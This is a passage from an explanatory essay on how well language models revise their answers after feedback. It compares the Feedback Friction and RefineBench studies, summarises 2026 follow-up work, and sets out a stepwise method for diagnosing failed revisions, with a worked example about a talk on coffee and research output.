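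Human annotators agreed with 96% of o4-mini's labels in a sample, so the sorting was consistent. However, the name "resistance" is misleading because the category includes any failure to use sound feedback, whether the model ignored the advice, misunderstood it, or tried to follow it and made another mistake. The instructions to o4-mini also offered the label "too complicated" for problems beyond the model's knowledge, but the published results don't report it separately. It is often impossible to tell from a transcript whether a model could have done what the feedback recommended.

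One of the published examples is hard to classify. Asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, Llama 4 Scout chose wheat, citing Norman Borlaug's work on high-yielding varieties. After feedback that it should look for an earlier crop, which included no new facts, it chose wheat again for the same reason. Repeating an answer after learning that it is wrong looks like resistance, but the model may also have lacked the information to choose another crop. Wheat is also a defensible answer given how the Green Revolution began.

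Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested several explanations for the failures and found little support for them:

- **Confidence.** Models that gave their first answer a higher probability were not consistently less likely to correct it.
- **Familiarity.** Llama 3.3 was not consistently better or worse at correcting answers about subjects with more visits to their Wikipedia pages.
- **Length of the reasoning.** Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication, although the longer problems were harder at the start.
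- **A core of stubborn questions.** Three Llama models failed 141 different five-digit multiplications between them, but only one defeated all three. The overlap was larger on AIME, at 5 of 14.

These tests make simple versions of each explanation less likely but don't rule out every version. The test of reasoning length, for instance, used one model and one kind of arithmetic.

Part of the gap arises because models repeat answers they have already tried. When the researchers had the models generate 25 answers and discarded the repeats of earlier attempts, accuracy rose but stayed below the ceiling. Some of that rise may have come from better guessing, because removing known wrong answers improves the odds even for a model that ignores the feedback.

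*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) suggests another cause. It studied six small models that operate software by writing commands, known as tool calls. After a call failed, the researchers added the call and its error message to the transcript. Every model became more likely to write the same call again. The models' most likely output reproduced the failed call exactly on 19% of items, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the failed call in the transcript, whatever the error message said. A model that seems to resist correction may therefore be copying its failed attempt, at least if the model is small.

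### Why the two studies differ

*RefineBench* gives feedback that states what the response must include. If the feedback is "the response should convert the flux into a photon flux", a model can add that step, and the judge will probably pass the item. *Feedback Friction* gives hints without revealing the correct answer, so a model may follow three correct hints about an AIME problem, make a mistake in the fourth step, and get no credit.

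The scoring widens the difference, because *RefineBench* uses a judge that has no reference answer, while most tasks in *Feedback Friction* are scored by comparing the final answer with a known one. The tasks also differ. Many checklist items in *RefineBench* can be met by adding something, such as an explanation or a named concept, which rarely requires a chain of steps that all have to be right.

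Together, the two studies suggest that models are good at adding what the feedback describes, but less reliable at working out what it only points to. The criterion "the talk should state a clear research question" is closer to the first case, while "every calculation in the talk should be correct" is closer to the second.

### Results from 2026

Newer models have surpassed the ones in both studies, but later work still finds that the content of the feedback matters a lot. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (February 2026) tested GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models on hard mathematics, programming and reasoning tasks, with several rounds of feedback from a teacher. GPT-5 consistently did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but all four models left many problems unsolved.

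*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (June 2026) separates the effect of feedback from the effect of repeated attempts. The researchers tested thirteen open models as both students and teachers. Models improved only slightly more with their own feedback than by revising without feedback. Feedback from the strongest outside teachers helped much more. They conclude that the ability to act on feedback, and not only its availability, is a central bottleneck.

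In the most recent results, from Yen and colleagues, models given rubric-based critiques on tasks requiring specialist knowledge fixed about twice as many failures as they did by making independent new attempts. When told only that an attempt had failed, they fixed about as many as by starting again, and they did no better with critiques from a critic that hadn't seen the rubric.

In programming, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 17 to 26 points higher when it learned after each attempt that its code had failed than when it made five independent attempts. On the specialist tasks, the same kind of feedback added only 1 point on average across six models. Yen and colleagues explain that Sonnet can work out for itself why a program failed, but not that an expert wanted something nobody had mentioned. A bare verdict is therefore dangling data on the specialist tasks, even though it is useful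 feedback in programming.

### Diagnosing a failed revision

These experiments suggest a way to find out why a revision failed. The tester goes back to the failing draft and adds one kind of help at a time until the reviser succeeds. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did something similar with three strengths of feedback, but a full diagnosis needs more steps.

Suppose the coffee talk reports that researchers who drink more coffee publish more papers. The talk fails the criterion about the strongest objection, and so does a control revision made without the criterion.

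| Help added | In the coffee talk | Likely cause if the revision now passes |
|---|---|---|
| The criterion | "The talk should answer the strongest objection to its finding." | The model didn't know that this was wanted |
| The failed part | "Your conclusion doesn't consider other explanations for the correlation." | The model hadn't noticed the failure |
| How to fix it | "Long working hours could explain both. Compare people who work similar hours." | The model lacked the skill to find a remedy |
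| An example | A talk on another subject that answers its strongest objection | The wording didn't make the standard clear |
| Facts or tools | The speaker's data on working hours | The model lacked information or equipment |

The example should come from a different subject, so the reviser can't copy the answer from it. Two or three examples are better than one, for the reason Sadler gave. A tester who suspects the wording is unclear should try the examples straight after the criterion, before any detailed instructions for the fix, because those instructions could let the reviser succeed without understanding the standard.

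The last row covers cases like EvalAgent's request for charts, which a text-only model could not have met however well the request was explained. It also guards against false successes in the rows above. A reviser told to compare people with similar working hours, but given no data on hours, may invent some. The judge might pass that revision, so a person should check where any new facts came from.

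If the revision still fails after all five kinds of help, three explanations remain.

The criterion may conflict with the request, for example if the user asked for a two-minute talk with no caveats. To test this, the tester removes the conflicting part of the request and has the model revise again. If the revision now passes, the reviser could meet the criterion but not while doing what the user wanted, so either the criterion or the request has to change.

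The model may also be failing to apply the correction, or copying its earlier mistake. To check, the tester can give it the same help without the failed draft and have it write a new talk. If new talks usually pass and revisions usually fail, the old draft is hindering revision. This check is useful for any reviser because the revise-and-recheck test always puts the failing response in the prompt.

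Finally, the model may lack the skill to carry out the fix, even with full instructions and all the facts. Some revisers given the exact number of words to cut still missed the target length. Giving a stronger reviser the same draft and help would show whether the task is possible.

### Comparing the steps fairly

Each step also gives the reviser another chance to pass by luck. If it has a 20% chance of passing on each attempt, regardless of the help it gets, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five steps. If it did pass, the tester would credit whichever kind of help came last.

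To avoid this, the tester should make several revisions at each step, always starting from the original failing draft, and compare the pass rates. Suppose that each step gets 20 revisions, with these invented results:

| Help so far | Revisions that pass, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Criterion | 3 |
| Criterion and failed part | 4 |
| The above and how to fix it | 5 |
| The above and an example | 5 |
| The above and data on working hours | 18 |

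The small differences among the first four rows could easily be due to chance. The jump in the last row shows that adding the data helped, but the data may have worked only because the reviser already had the other help. The tester can check by running another 20 revisions with only the criterion and the data. If about 18 pass again, missing information was the whole problem. If only 6 pass, the reviser also needed some of the explanation.

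A failed revision can also have more than one cause. A reviser may overlook the weak part of the talk and lack the data to repair it, so neither kind of help would work alone. Testing every combination of five kinds of help would take 32 conditions for each draft, so it makes sense to try the steps in order first, then remove one kind of help at a time from the first combination that works.

### What a success shows

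If a model fails a criterion on its first attempt but meets it once shown the criterion, it probably already had the ability and needed to be told that the standard applied. The half-guided condition in *RefineBench* supports this reading, because responses improved on the items shown to the model and mostly didn't on the others. The *RuACT* experiment supports it too, because a model repeatedly failed some criteria but usually met them once the prompt stated them.

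The conclusion doesn't hold if the criterion contains the solution, as the checklist item with "1, 4, and 8" does. A simple check is to have someone who can't do the task read the criterion. If that person could then produce a passing response, the criterion contains more than a standard.

Even a genuine success doesn't prove that the model hadn't already learned the standard. It may have learned that academic talks deal with objections, but left them out to save space or because it gave other parts of the request more weight. In that case, the criterion changed only the model's priorities. This hardly matters to someone who only wants a better talk, but it matters to a developer who wants better first drafts, because a general instruction to be thorough may be enough for a model that has already learned the standard.

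### What a failure shows

A failed revision is weak evidence that the standard is meaningless. The clearest counterexample in *Feedback Friction* is a task that asks models to multiply numbers in base 16 instead of base 10. The standard is clear because each problem has exactly one right answer, which a calculator can find. The feedback included the intermediate products and withheld only the final sum, yet no model got more than 20% of the problems right after ten attempts. GPT-4.1 mini's comments on this task were sometimes faulty, but the standard was still definite.

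The same is true of less exact standards. Sadler observed that experienced teachers often recognize excellent work easily but struggle to describe what they are looking for. Readers largely agree on which essays are coherent, but a criterion such as "the essay should be coherent" may leave a reviser with little idea of what to do because it doesn't convey the standard those readers share.

To find out whether a standard is empty, a tester has to look at people's judgments as well as a model's revisions. Several people who know the field can study a few talks that supposedly meet the criterion and a few that don't, then sort new talks independently. If they agree well beyond chance, the criterion refers to something real, even if no model can yet produce it. If they still can't agree on which talks are profound, then "the talk should be profound" gives a reviser no common standard to meet.
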